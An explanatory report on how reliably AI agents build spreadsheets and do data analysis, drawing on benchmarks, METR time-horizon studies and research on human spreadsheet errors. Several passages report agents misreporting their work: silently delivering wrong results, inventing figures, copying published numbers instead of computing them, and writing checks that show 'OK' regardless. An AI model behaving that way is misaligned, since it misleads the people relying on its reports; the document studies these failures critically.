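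The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Many workbooks failed for reasons other than their numbers, so the researchers report accuracy separately. The highest accuracy was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty and above, and 45% (nine of 20) on the hard ones. These figures count whole tasks, and one wrong, missing or hard-coded answer is enough to fail a task. A task can have as many as 130 questions, so a failed workbook may still contain mostly correct answers.

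The researchers also give each workbook a weighted score out of 100, which makes the agents look much better. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 at its highest effort setting. But an agent that returned the starting file unchanged would generally score about 50. Many of the criteria concern layout and formatting, so a workbook can score well even if its answers are useless.

The same model's pass rate could vary widely between harnesses, but its accuracy was similar in all the commercial products. The choice of product therefore seems to affect how easy the workbook is to use more than whether its numbers are right.

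The leading agents solved most of the easy tasks, and nearly all agents did well on standard calculations such as bond prices and comparisons of budgets with actual spending, so these errors don't mean that agents are bad at arithmetic. Every agent also got the right answers in one hard task that mainly required applying fixed rules. The 50-state calculation is much simpler than most of MBABench-2.0 because it needs only some divisions and a sort. A leading agent will probably get the formula right if it has the right inputs and interprets the request correctly.

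### Why strong agents misread more than they miscalculate

Poeltl and colleagues looked at every workbook with a wrong answer and assigned it to one of five causes. The last column adds an invented counterpart from the 50-state task:

| Cause | Share | Example from the test | In the 50-state task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | The agent paid the full monthly salary twice a month | Growth in total income instead of income per person |
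| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | It compared a profit that included other income with a budget that left it out | 2019 figures from an old release, 2024 figures from a new one |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | It built the model but left every answer blank | A growth column full of error codes |
| Implementation error | 11% | It included 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 | Dividing by the new value instead of the old one |
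| Missing sense check | 2% | It let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made a market about 50 times too large | Growth of over 100,000% because one population figure is in thousands |

The mix of causes depends strongly on the model. For the Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85% of the workbooks with wrong answers, and errors in building or delivering the workbook accounted for 13%. For the agents running on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building and delivery errors, but they misread instructions and showed poor judgement about as often as the weaker ones.

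A likely reason is that agents get feedback on one kind of mistake but not the other. When a formula displays an error code, a capable agent can repair it and recalculate. But if the agent misreads "income growth" as growth in total income, every formula still works, the totals add up, and any checks it builds rest on the same misreading. Better programming skills don't help, because the formulas already do what the agent intended.

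The comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat. Each workbook counts under only one cause, so if a weak agent misread the instructions and also delivered a file full of error codes, only one of those mistakes is counted. Weaker agents may therefore misread instructions more often than the statistics show.

The largest example in the test, a task called DayMonthYear, requires the agent to forecast a company's finances for each of 3,653 days, value the company and answer 130 questions. One question is how much cash came in from shareholders during a period, and the correct answer is 26.4 million. Seven agents instead gave 933.6 million, the financial model's correct figure for the total amount that shareholders had paid in.

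When seven agents misread a question in the same way, its wording may be part of the cause. The researchers revised the instructions to remove ambiguities but left out examples and explicit formulas, because people seldom include them in real requests. Someone who delegates a task can be more explicit. In the 50-state task, the analyst could write "growth in income per person, not adjusted for inflation, as a percentage of the 2019 value", which rules out the wrong denominator and several other misreadings.

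Agents can also skip steps that a professional would know to take. In DayMonthYear, the agent has to value the company on 20 July 2027. Excel's standard function for this would give the value on 31 December 2026, so the agent has to add 201 days of growth. If it skips this adjustment, the result still looks reasonable. Mixing two releases of the state data is the same kind of mistake.

A misunderstanding spreads through a column just as the wrong denominator does. The agent decides once what "income" means and uses that meaning for all 50 states. Every row then has the same error, so a reviewer who looks only for a row that stands out will miss it.

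### Right answers in fragile workbooks

A workbook can have all the right answers and still be hard to reuse. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's web product Claude Cowork, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions in DayMonthYear correctly, but its workbook still failed. The agent had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period in the workbook's model, and the model broke when someone made large changes to important inputs.

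Fixed timelines were common. In that task, 11 of the 14 agents outside the researchers' own harness built a timeline that a user couldn't extend without editing it by hand. In another, Kimi K3 typed in the first date and copied it across 145 monthly columns. The 50-state workbook would have the same fault if the agent wrote 2019 and 2024 directly into its formulas. When the 2025 figures came out, somebody would have to find and change every formula that contained a year, and might miss some. If the formulas took the years from two labelled cells and looked up the matching data, the user would only have to add the new figures and change one cell.

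Some agents also typed results into the summary sheet instead of linking to them. Grok 4.6 did this in a workbook about Bosch, where the sales and profit margins on the summary were fixed numbers. In the 50-state task, if such a summary listed Florida fourth and the analyst then corrected Florida's income, the main table would change but the summary would still list Florida fourth.

On harder tasks, agents also tended to put many steps into one cell by nesting functions. A reviewer who doubts a result can't see the intermediate values and has to take the formula apart. Claude Fable 5.1 solved a hard task correctly this way, but the workbook had such formulas in roughly 150,000 cells.

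In the 50-state calculation, an agent could look up all four figures and calculate growth in a single cell, or it could put income per person in 2019 and 2024 in separate columns and calculate growth in a third. The results would be identical, but the separate columns would make errors easier to spot. If one state's population had an extra zero, they would show an income of $5,000 per person next to neighbours at $50,000, which most readers would notice.

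Nearly all the agents included a sheet of automatic checks, often with a single cell on the front page to show whether everything was in order. These can give false reassurance. Grok 4.6 wrote this formula for one of its summary cells:

=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")

Each of the 24 cells from D7 to D30 holds the result of one check. The formula counts how many of them contain the word "FAIL" and displays "OK" if there are none. But a check can break, for instance by adding a number to text. Its cell then contains an error code such as #VALUE! instead of "FAIL", so the formula doesn't count it. If all 24 checks broke, the front page would still show "OK". A safer formula would count the cells that contain "PASS" and display "OK" only if there are 24.

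Poeltl and colleagues found this fault in dozens of workbooks built by several agents. Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake in Claude for Excel, where one summary read "ALL CHECKS PASS" although the debt payment calculation contained error codes.

Other checks worked as written but couldn't have failed. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. Checking that the ranks in the 50-state workbook run from 1 to 50 would be almost as uninformative, because they would do so even if the growth formula were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 was better than most at testing results against outside figures, but only in Claude Code and Claude Cowork. It did less of this in Claude for Excel.

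### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

People make spreadsheet errors too. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong. Panko also lists 85 spreadsheets from real organisations. Specialists had inspected these, typically for several days each, and found errors in 94% of them.

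Experience may not reduce people's spreadsheet errors much. One experiment covered in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates, business students with little experience and business students who had spent at least 250 hours developing spreadsheets. Working together had a clearer effect in another experiment, where students working alone got 5.6% of cells wrong, pairs 3.8% and groups of four 1.9%.

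Estimates are lower for spreadsheets in actual use. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, point out that the usual figure of about 5% of formulas came from five studies covering only 43 spreadsheets. They audited 50 more and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of the formula cells, depending on the definition of an error (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*). These figures may be too low. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that the auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and could have missed many errors of the kind that software doesn't find.

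People also repeat their mistakes down a column. Powell and colleagues distinguish between an error and the number of cells it affects, so they would count the wrong growth formula as one error affecting 50 cells. According to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), the average error in their audit affected about ten cells.

Many of these errors did no damage. In another study, Powell and colleagues audited 25 spreadsheets and discussed each suspicious formula with the person who had built the file. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The other 16 had 117 errors, but 47 of these changed no result, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. The largest error was over $100 million.

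How agents compare with people depends on whether one counts errors by cell or by workbook. In the modelling tasks of SpreadsheetBench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 got about 10% of the cells wrong, several times the human rates. Agents look better by workbook. Inspectors found errors in 94% of people's spreadsheets in one collection and 64% in another, whereas the most accurate agent in MBABench-2.0 gave a wrong answer in 41% of the tasks of medium difficulty and above.

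Neither comparison is fair. SpreadsheetBench 2 compares values, so a single wrong formula makes every result that depends on it count as wrong too, but auditors count only the faulty formulas, which makes people look better. For whole workbooks, auditors record even harmless errors, while the accuracy figure in MBABench-2.0 counts only errors that change an answer, which favours the agents. The tasks, time available and workbook sizes also differ.

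A direct comparison would need people and agents to do the same tasks. Poeltl and colleagues chose not to run one, arguing that the human pass rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. That's true, but testing even one such group would show whether 16% is poor by human standards or the pass mark is very high.

The human studies also leave out many of the mistakes that agents make. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't tell from a spreadsheet whether its author misunderstood the problem, and that they had no practical way to check most of the input data. But misreading the problem was the leading cause of wrong answers in MBABench-2.0, and wrong inputs are common when agents collect data from the web. People surely make both kinds of mistake, but the published error rates for spreadsheets hardly include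 them.

When somebody finds an error in a spreadsheet that a person built, they can also ask that person about it. Many of the people whose spreadsheets Powell and colleagues audited weren't surprised by the faults. Some knew that a formula wasn't quite right but had seen that it gave the correct answer, and others knew that nobody used the result any more. An analyst who inherits a colleague's 50-state workbook can ask the colleague which release the 2019 figures came from and why. With an agent's workbook, the analyst has to look for the answer in the transcript, if the product has kept one.

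## Is the work more reliable when the agent writes code?

Agents usually do better on data work when they can write code, because a program repeats steps more dependably than a model working through them one at a time. A program can still run without an error and give the wrong answer. Code prevents many mistakes in copying and calculating, but it does much less to stop an agent from choosing the wrong data.

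### What a script improves

An agent that collects 200 figures in a browser has to find, read and copy each one, and it can make a mistake at any step. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) argues that clicking is unreliable because it breaks a task into many small actions whose meaning depends on the page. A script can replace most of these actions with a few lines of code.

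The analyst can run the same script again when the statistics agency revises its data. The script applies the same instructions to all 50 states, so it won't read the wrong column for Kansas alone. It also records which file the figures came from and how it calculated growth, while a number that an agent typed into a cell has no such record. *TabClean* (2026) takes this approach to cleaning messy tables. Its agents study a small corrected sample and write a Python program that cleans further data without any model.

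*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much code helps by giving 11 models 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting app. Many tasks required finding every item that met a condition, such as all the unavailable songs in a user's favourites. At first the models could only call the products' functions one by one, and then they could also call them from Python code.

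All 11 models did better with code. Their average success rate rose from 55% to 64%, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 69% to 81%. The average number of tool calls fell from 60 to 16. Success rates rose most, by around 10 percentage points, on tasks that involved filtering, complete retrieval or calculation, and least, by 7.6 points, on tasks where the agent had to judge an exact limit, such as whether a room was large enough. Even with code, no model succeeded in all three attempts on more than 69% of the tasks. The models never had to click through web pages, so the results don't show directly how writing code compares with using a browser.

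### How a script can fail without an error message

Suppose the agent has downloaded one file with incomes and another with populations, and writes these two lines of Python:

```
data = income.merge(population, on="state")
data["income_2019"] = pd.to_numeric(data["income_2019"], errors="coerce").fillna(0)
```

The first line joins the files by state name and, by default, keeps only names that appear in both. If the income file marks two states with footnote asterisks (`Alaska *` and `Hawaii *`) and the population file doesn't, the join drops both states. The script then ranks the other 48 and finishes normally.

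The second line turns the 2019 incomes into numbers. An entry it can't convert, such as `300,000 (p)` for a preliminary figure, becomes a blank and then a zero. That state's growth comes out as infinite, which a reader would probably notice. But if the script also adds up all the states, the national total is only a little too low.

The opposite can happen too, when a script treats a code for missing data as a real number. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a survey in which an income of 999,996 meant the person hadn't answered. The published study didn't explain how this code was handled. Agents that tried to reproduce the study had to guess at this and three similar choices, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents from run to run.

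Duplicate downloads, like those in the broadband-map study, can also distort the results. If the folder has two copies of the 2024 incomes and the script adds up all the rows for each state, a rise of 20% becomes 140%, which looks absurd. But if the incomes for both years are duplicated, the growth rates are still right, and only the incomes per person are twice what they should be.

Programmers often include an error handler, which is code that runs if a step fails. Suppose the script requests each state's data separately and the request for Ohio fails. The handler should stop the script or leave the cell blank. If it instead fills in a default, such as the national average, Ohio ends up near the middle of the ranking with a believable growth rate.

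An agent may also make up data to test its script before it has the real figures. If the download then fails and the agent leaves the made-up data in place, the script still produces a complete but fictional ranking.

A required answer format can lead a model to invent values. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about information that their input didn't contain, such as the mood of the replies to a post when no replies were visible. In free text, GPT-5.5 pointed out the missing data 98% of the time. When the answer had to include a field for the mood, it invented a mood in all 40 attempts. An option to answer "insufficient evidence" helped only the leading models. A table that requires a number for every state may cause the same problem, so an analyst should still allow blank cells.

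The source can also fail silently. Many statistics offices offer an API, which lets programs request data directly. The API may return an empty table instead of an error message if a request contains a term it doesn't recognise. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 of 192 test runs ended with an empty reply. Agents tried another term in only 11 of these and never found one that worked. In 41% of the silent failures, the agent wrongly reported that there was nothing to find, though sometimes with a caveat, and in 12% it made up a figure.

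### Passing tests and being ready to use

Programmers catch some of these faults with automatic tests, which run the code on inputs with known results. In its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much such tests miss. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent couldn't see the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions.

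The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. The researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use as it stood. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a solution, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the developers took to do the whole task.

The problems in the four solutions that passed were mostly things like missing documentation and too few tests of their own. These matter a lot in a large shared project, but much less in a script for one ranking. One of the four also didn't do its main job correctly, which is more serious for data work, although we can't tell much from a single case about how common this is. The repair times are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the original solutions.

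METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger follow-up. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke existing code or didn't solve the problem.

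These agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

### Running code and right answers

The test most like the 50-state task used data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs for 30 requests, which ranged from single figures to rankings of countries. An answer counted as right only if the program ran, used the right dataset and filters, and gave the right values in the right unit and layout. The model attempted each request three times in each of four setups:

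| What the model received | Programs that ran | Right answers | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request and the dataset's name | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| The same, plus a description of the dataset's codes and units | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The description, plus up to two retries with error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The description, plus up to two retries without error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

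The dataset description helped because it listed the codes the program needed. The model chose the wrong filters in 39 of 90 runs without the description and in four with it. An analyst can give an agent the same help by attaching the statistics agency's table guide.

Retries also helped, but the error messages did not increase the number of right answers. As in spreadsheets, an error message can reveal a crash but not a wrong choice of data. The model got another attempt only when a program failed to run or its output broke the basic format, so it never got one when a program ran smoothly with the wrong data. Part of the benefit of retries may come from a quirk of the test. In the second setup, its safety filter rejected 15 of the 90 programs because they loaded a particular module.

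In the third setup, 15 of the 21 wrong answers had the wrong unit or layout, so not all the silent errors were wrong numbers. The same setup scored only 53.3% on an earlier version of the test, which didn't specify how to label rankings and units. Necula found that most of the difference between the two versions came from correct answers in an unexpected form. The test covered only one model, with extended reasoning switched off, but it was also easier than many real tasks because every request named the dataset.

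Agents also make errors when looking for data. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), agents had to find the right files among hundreds before analysing them. The best agents failed to identify the right data in nearly 20% of tasks, and the highest share of correct results was 61.1%.

When an agent fails at data analysis, it usually still delivers something that looks like an answer. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which an existing data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. In one task, it had to put two top-five lists side by side, but its code didn't specify which rows belonged together, so the program combined every row of one list with every row of the other and produced 25 rows instead of five. In another, a join dropped a whole year of data without warning.

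The researchers built a system that compares each step with the data the agent has already seen. For example, it rejects a join like the one that produced 25 rows and prompts the agent to specify how to match the rows. On the same 1,054 tasks, the system reduced silent errors from 405 to 289. Errors in joining and reshaping data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, but errors in selecting data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can often detect a faulty join, but it is much harder to detect when the agent should have used a different column or year.

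### Reproducing published analyses

Agents are much more reliable when someone else has already written the analysis code. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun the code behind published research. The agent gets the code, the data and a short guide, and has to install the necessary software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark, and the next best scored 97.4%.

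The correction was necessary because an agent could give the right answer without running the analysis. In the original 45 tasks, the researchers found 20 with shortcuts, such as answers the agent could read from an existing file, and 15 with errors. The top scores stayed high after they fixed these problems.

The harness still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex but only 51.3% in the harness that came with the benchmark. When the researchers classified 56 failures across four harnesses, the most common cause was calculating or reporting the wrong quantity (18 cases). In one run, broken links had left the data folder empty. Instead of repairing them, the agent looked up the paper's results on the web and submitted a figure from a different experiment.

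Agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that wrote their own. The gap was about the same on tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so harder tasks alone don't explain it. An analyst who already has a working script for last year's ranking therefore has reason to ask the agent to update it rather than write a new one.

Nadgir and colleagues also had five members of their own team reproduce results from 20 other papers, with and without an agent. The work took about twice as long without the agent. However, they had no independently verified answers for these papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the faster work was correct.

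A larger test covered 221 results from 54 social-science papers. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, found that Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right, and every result in 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the results right, and every result in 35.8% of the papers. Codex with the same model had scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench, so a high score on one collection of code doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Codex often stopped when software packages were missing or file paths worked only on the original researchers' computers. Those failures were visible, but about a quarter of the answers it did give were wrong.

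Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and Claude Code and Codex both recognised all ten. But when the researchers also supplied the published papers, Claude Code recognised only 63.3% of these tasks and Codex 90%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. An agent that comes across a published ranking of the 50 states could do the same.

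Results are much worse when agents have to write the analysis themselves. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents had the data and a description of each paper's methods, but not the paper or its code. The strongest agent reproduced a little over 40% of the statistical estimates exactly. Some errors may be due to gaps in the descriptions, which rarely cover every choice, such as what to do with an income of 999,996. An analyst's one-sentence request leaves out far more, but growth rates are much simpler to calculate than most published statistics.

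### Choosing between code and the browser

Code is the better choice for the 50-state task because the figures are available as files, and most of the remaining work is matching, dividing and sorting. It is less suitable for websites without a download or an API, where a script has to extract the figures from the page. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) compared model-written scripts with browsing agents on pages that didn't require a login. On simple pages, the scripts extracted everything correctly in 93% or 82% of runs, depending on the software library, and both agents always succeeded. On complicated pages, the scripts succeeded in 80% and 20% of runs, and the agents in 57% and 100%. The models were old, but the results show that a script isn't automatically more accurate. The researchers still consider agents excessive for simple pages, where a script can be easier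 and faster.

The main argument against code is that a single mistake can affect every row, like a wrong formula copied down a column. Running the script again gives the same wrong result, and asking the agent to write a new one may not help either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that when agents failed programming tasks without noticing, five attempts by the same model typically contained nearly the same wrong solution. The agent had misread the task in the same way each time. So if two scripts by the same agent produce identical rankings, the ranking may still be wrong.

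Mistakes can also accumulate if the agent keeps extending its own work. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents build on errors they haven't noticed, and agents that review code can barely tell correct code from incorrect code. But the study also found that once somebody has verified agent-written code, it is nearly as good to build on as human-written code.

A short script is easier to verify than hundreds of separate clicks, which favours code for data work. If Alaska and Hawaii are missing, a reviewer can look for the cause in the line that joins the two files, and correcting that line restores both states. An analyst who can't read Python can still rerun the script, but needs someone else to check the code.

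## Why can a mostly correct table still be unusable?

One wrong figure can spoil much of a ranking. Suppose an agent collects 199 of the 200 inputs for the 50-state task correctly, but the last one is wrong and moves a state from 40th place to 5th. The 35 states that should be 5th to 39th each move down a place, so 36 of the 50 ranks are wrong.

### Small error rates add up

Suppose the agent gets each input right with probability *p*, and an error in one cell makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *n* inputs are right is then *p*ⁿ. For 200 inputs:

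| Chance that each input is right | Wrong inputs in an average table | Chance that all 200 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

If an agent gets each figure right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a table of 200 figures has only a 13% chance of having no errors. Each of the table's 50 growth rates depends on four of these figures, so about two growth rates will be wrong on average. For a 95% chance of a perfect table, the agent could make only about one error in 3,900 figures.

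### Errors come in clusters

In practice, agents' errors are far from independent. In the financial modelling tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 got 89.7% of the required cells right on average, and a task had about 1,160 of them. If errors were independent, the chance of completing a task of that size would be about 1 in 10⁵⁵, but the model completed 34 of the 100 tasks. The template tasks had 66 cells on average. Independent errors would give a perfect result on about 0.4% of them, but the model achieved one on 52.6%.

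These estimates treat every task as average in size. Differences in size alone could explain the 34% only if a large share of the tasks involved just a handful of cells. A better explanation is that some tasks are much harder than others, and that one bad decision within a task makes many cells wrong. The 34 completed workbooks had every cell right, so the other 66 must have averaged about 84% of cells correct, or roughly one wrong cell in six.

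The same thing could happen in the 50-state task. Suppose the analyst has it done 100 times and 99% of all the inputs are right. If the errors are scattered at random, about 13 runs are perfect. But the cell-level accuracy would also be 99% if 95 runs were perfect and the agent pasted in the District of Columbia by mistake in each of the other five, putting 42 figures in the wrong rows each time.

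Clustering makes some errors easier to find. If an analyst checks ten random inputs against the source, the chance of finding an error is 91% when 42 cells are wrong, but only 10% when two are. An analyst who finds a wrong cell should look for the cause before correcting it, because the same cause has probably affected other cells.

Counting decisions instead of cells can help. The 50-state task depends on perhaps ten decisions, such as what "income" means, which release to use and how to match the rows. If the agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each decision right, it has a 60% chance of getting all ten right, and that chance would be about the same for 500 counties. An analyst can review ten decisions much faster than 200 cells, though this won't catch a stray typing error.

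### How errors travel between steps

A step that works correctly can still pass on an error from an earlier one. Suppose the agent downloads the income file for 2018 by mistake and saves it as `income_2019.csv`. The script reads the file, joins it to the right populations, applies the right formula and sorts the states. Every growth rate now covers six years instead of five, but the ranking looks normal. The file name makes the mistake harder to find, because the script appears to use 2019 data.

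The summaries that replace earlier steps during compaction can pass on errors too. Suppose the agent took figures for 38 states from the newest release and 12 from an older one, but the summary lists the newest as the source for all 50. The agent can't see the pages that contradict this unless it reopens them, and it has little reason to. If the summary had left out the release, the agent might have looked it up.

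### The half-life model

If a task consists of many steps and one failed step ruins the result, longer tasks should fail more often. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a simple model. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured by the time a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It leads to the formula

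chance of success = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

where *t* is the time a person would need for the task and *T*₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *T*₅₀ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The calculation for the 200 inputs has the same form, with cells in place of minutes. At 99% accuracy per cell, the half-life is 69 cells.

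The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for a higher success rate. For a success rate of *p*, a task can be at most ln *p* / ln 0.5 times as long as *T*₅₀. That is about a third of *T*₅₀ for 80%, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%.

Ord's evidence came from METR, which had measured agents' success on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and how long the tasks took people. The half-life curve fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *T*₅₀ was 59 minutes, so the half-life curve predicts an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data were. Ord didn't test the fit formally, and noted that it might not hold for other kinds of task.

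### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord gave up the constant rate less than a year later. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) discusses a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = exp(−(*t* / λ)^*k*)

λ sets the time scale, and *k* determines how the risk changes. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, as in the half-life model, and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, so agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones.

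The difference is largest at the high success rates that data work usually needs. If an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, the half-life model predicts that it will succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. With a *k* of 0.6, the tasks would have to be about half a minute long. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord calls the 99% figures "deeply uncertain".

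Recent figures from actual work also fit the half-life model poorly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's internal research tasks on their own. In October 2026, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 21%, but the rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%.

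Agents may seem to fail less often as they get further into a task because they correct their mistakes, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task is constant. For example, if half the tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of failure each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, an agent succeeds on 72.5% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, that hourly success rate would mean 28% success on four-hour tasks. With the mix, the agent succeeds on 44%, and nearly all of its successes are on easy tasks.

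Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't separate these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. If agents fail mainly at the start, two one-hour runs are riskier than one two-hour run because they include two starts. Zhao found no evidence of this in METR's data across more than 600 combinations of model and method. For the five leading models in the older of two data sets, the results suggest that the risk doesn't fall as a task goes on. But that conclusion depends on assumptions the data can't confirm, and the results could also mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

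Another objection is that a long task may not be a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, much like a chess player's rating, so that a longer task is like a stronger opponent. This explains METR's results about as well as the half-life model does.

The half-life model also assumes that agents never recover from mistakes, although they can. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original study behind METR's data, examined failed runs by older and newer models. The newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked, but they still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves.

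Both difficulties are common in web data work, where a believable wrong figure triggers no error message. The benefit of self-correction therefore depends on how many errors the agent notices. If the agent has a 1% chance of getting each of the 200 inputs wrong, and errors are independent, fixing half of them raises the chance of a perfect table from 13% to 37%. Fixing nine out of ten raises it to 82%.

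### Success on average and success every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again on the same task. Suppose two agents each attempt ten data tasks five times:

| | Results | Average success | Tasks right in all five runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Always right on eight tasks, always wrong on two | 80% | 8 of 10 | 1 |
| Agent B | Right in four of five runs on every task | 80% | 0 of 10 | 0.36 |

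Agent A is easier to work with because after a few trials the analyst knows which eight tasks to hand over, whereas any result from agent B might be wrong.

If an agent has an independent 80% chance of success in each run, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding in all five runs, which researchers call pass^5, and a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once, which they call pass@5. Pass@5 is useful when a person can easily recognise the right answer among several. Pass^5 is more relevant to an analyst who updates the ranking every quarter without checking it, because the agent has to be right every time.

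The consistency score in the table comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, so a high average doesn't mean that the agent is good at the tasks.

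The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 26 in customer service and 165 from GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. All the models had low consistency, so they often failed when they repeated a task they could solve. On GAIA, which is closer to web data work, the models' overall reliability had barely improved in two years, although their accuracy had risen. Besides consistency, the overall reliability score covers how well models cope with technical faults and reworded instructions, and how well their stated confidence matches their results.

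Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. Many models were also sensitive to wording, so an analyst who rephrases last quarter's request without changing its meaning may get a different result. On GAIA, the models' confidence had not become a noticeably better indicator of which answers were right, so it is a poor guide to which run to trust.

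Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each test, and another might have produced steadier results. They also set the models' randomness to zero where possible, which may make the agents look more reliable than they are at ordinary settings.

Software tasks show somewhat more agreement between runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding that all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Even so, according to another analysis that Zhao cites, the length of task at which agents succeed half the time falls by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 when success requires four successful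 runs out of four.

A successful trial run is therefore some evidence that an agent can do the task, but not proof that the next run will be right.

### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon, which is *T*₅₀ in the half-life model, is the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. The 80% horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. Both are measured by how long the task takes a human, not how long an agent can work without help. METR usually runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

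| Model | Measured | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
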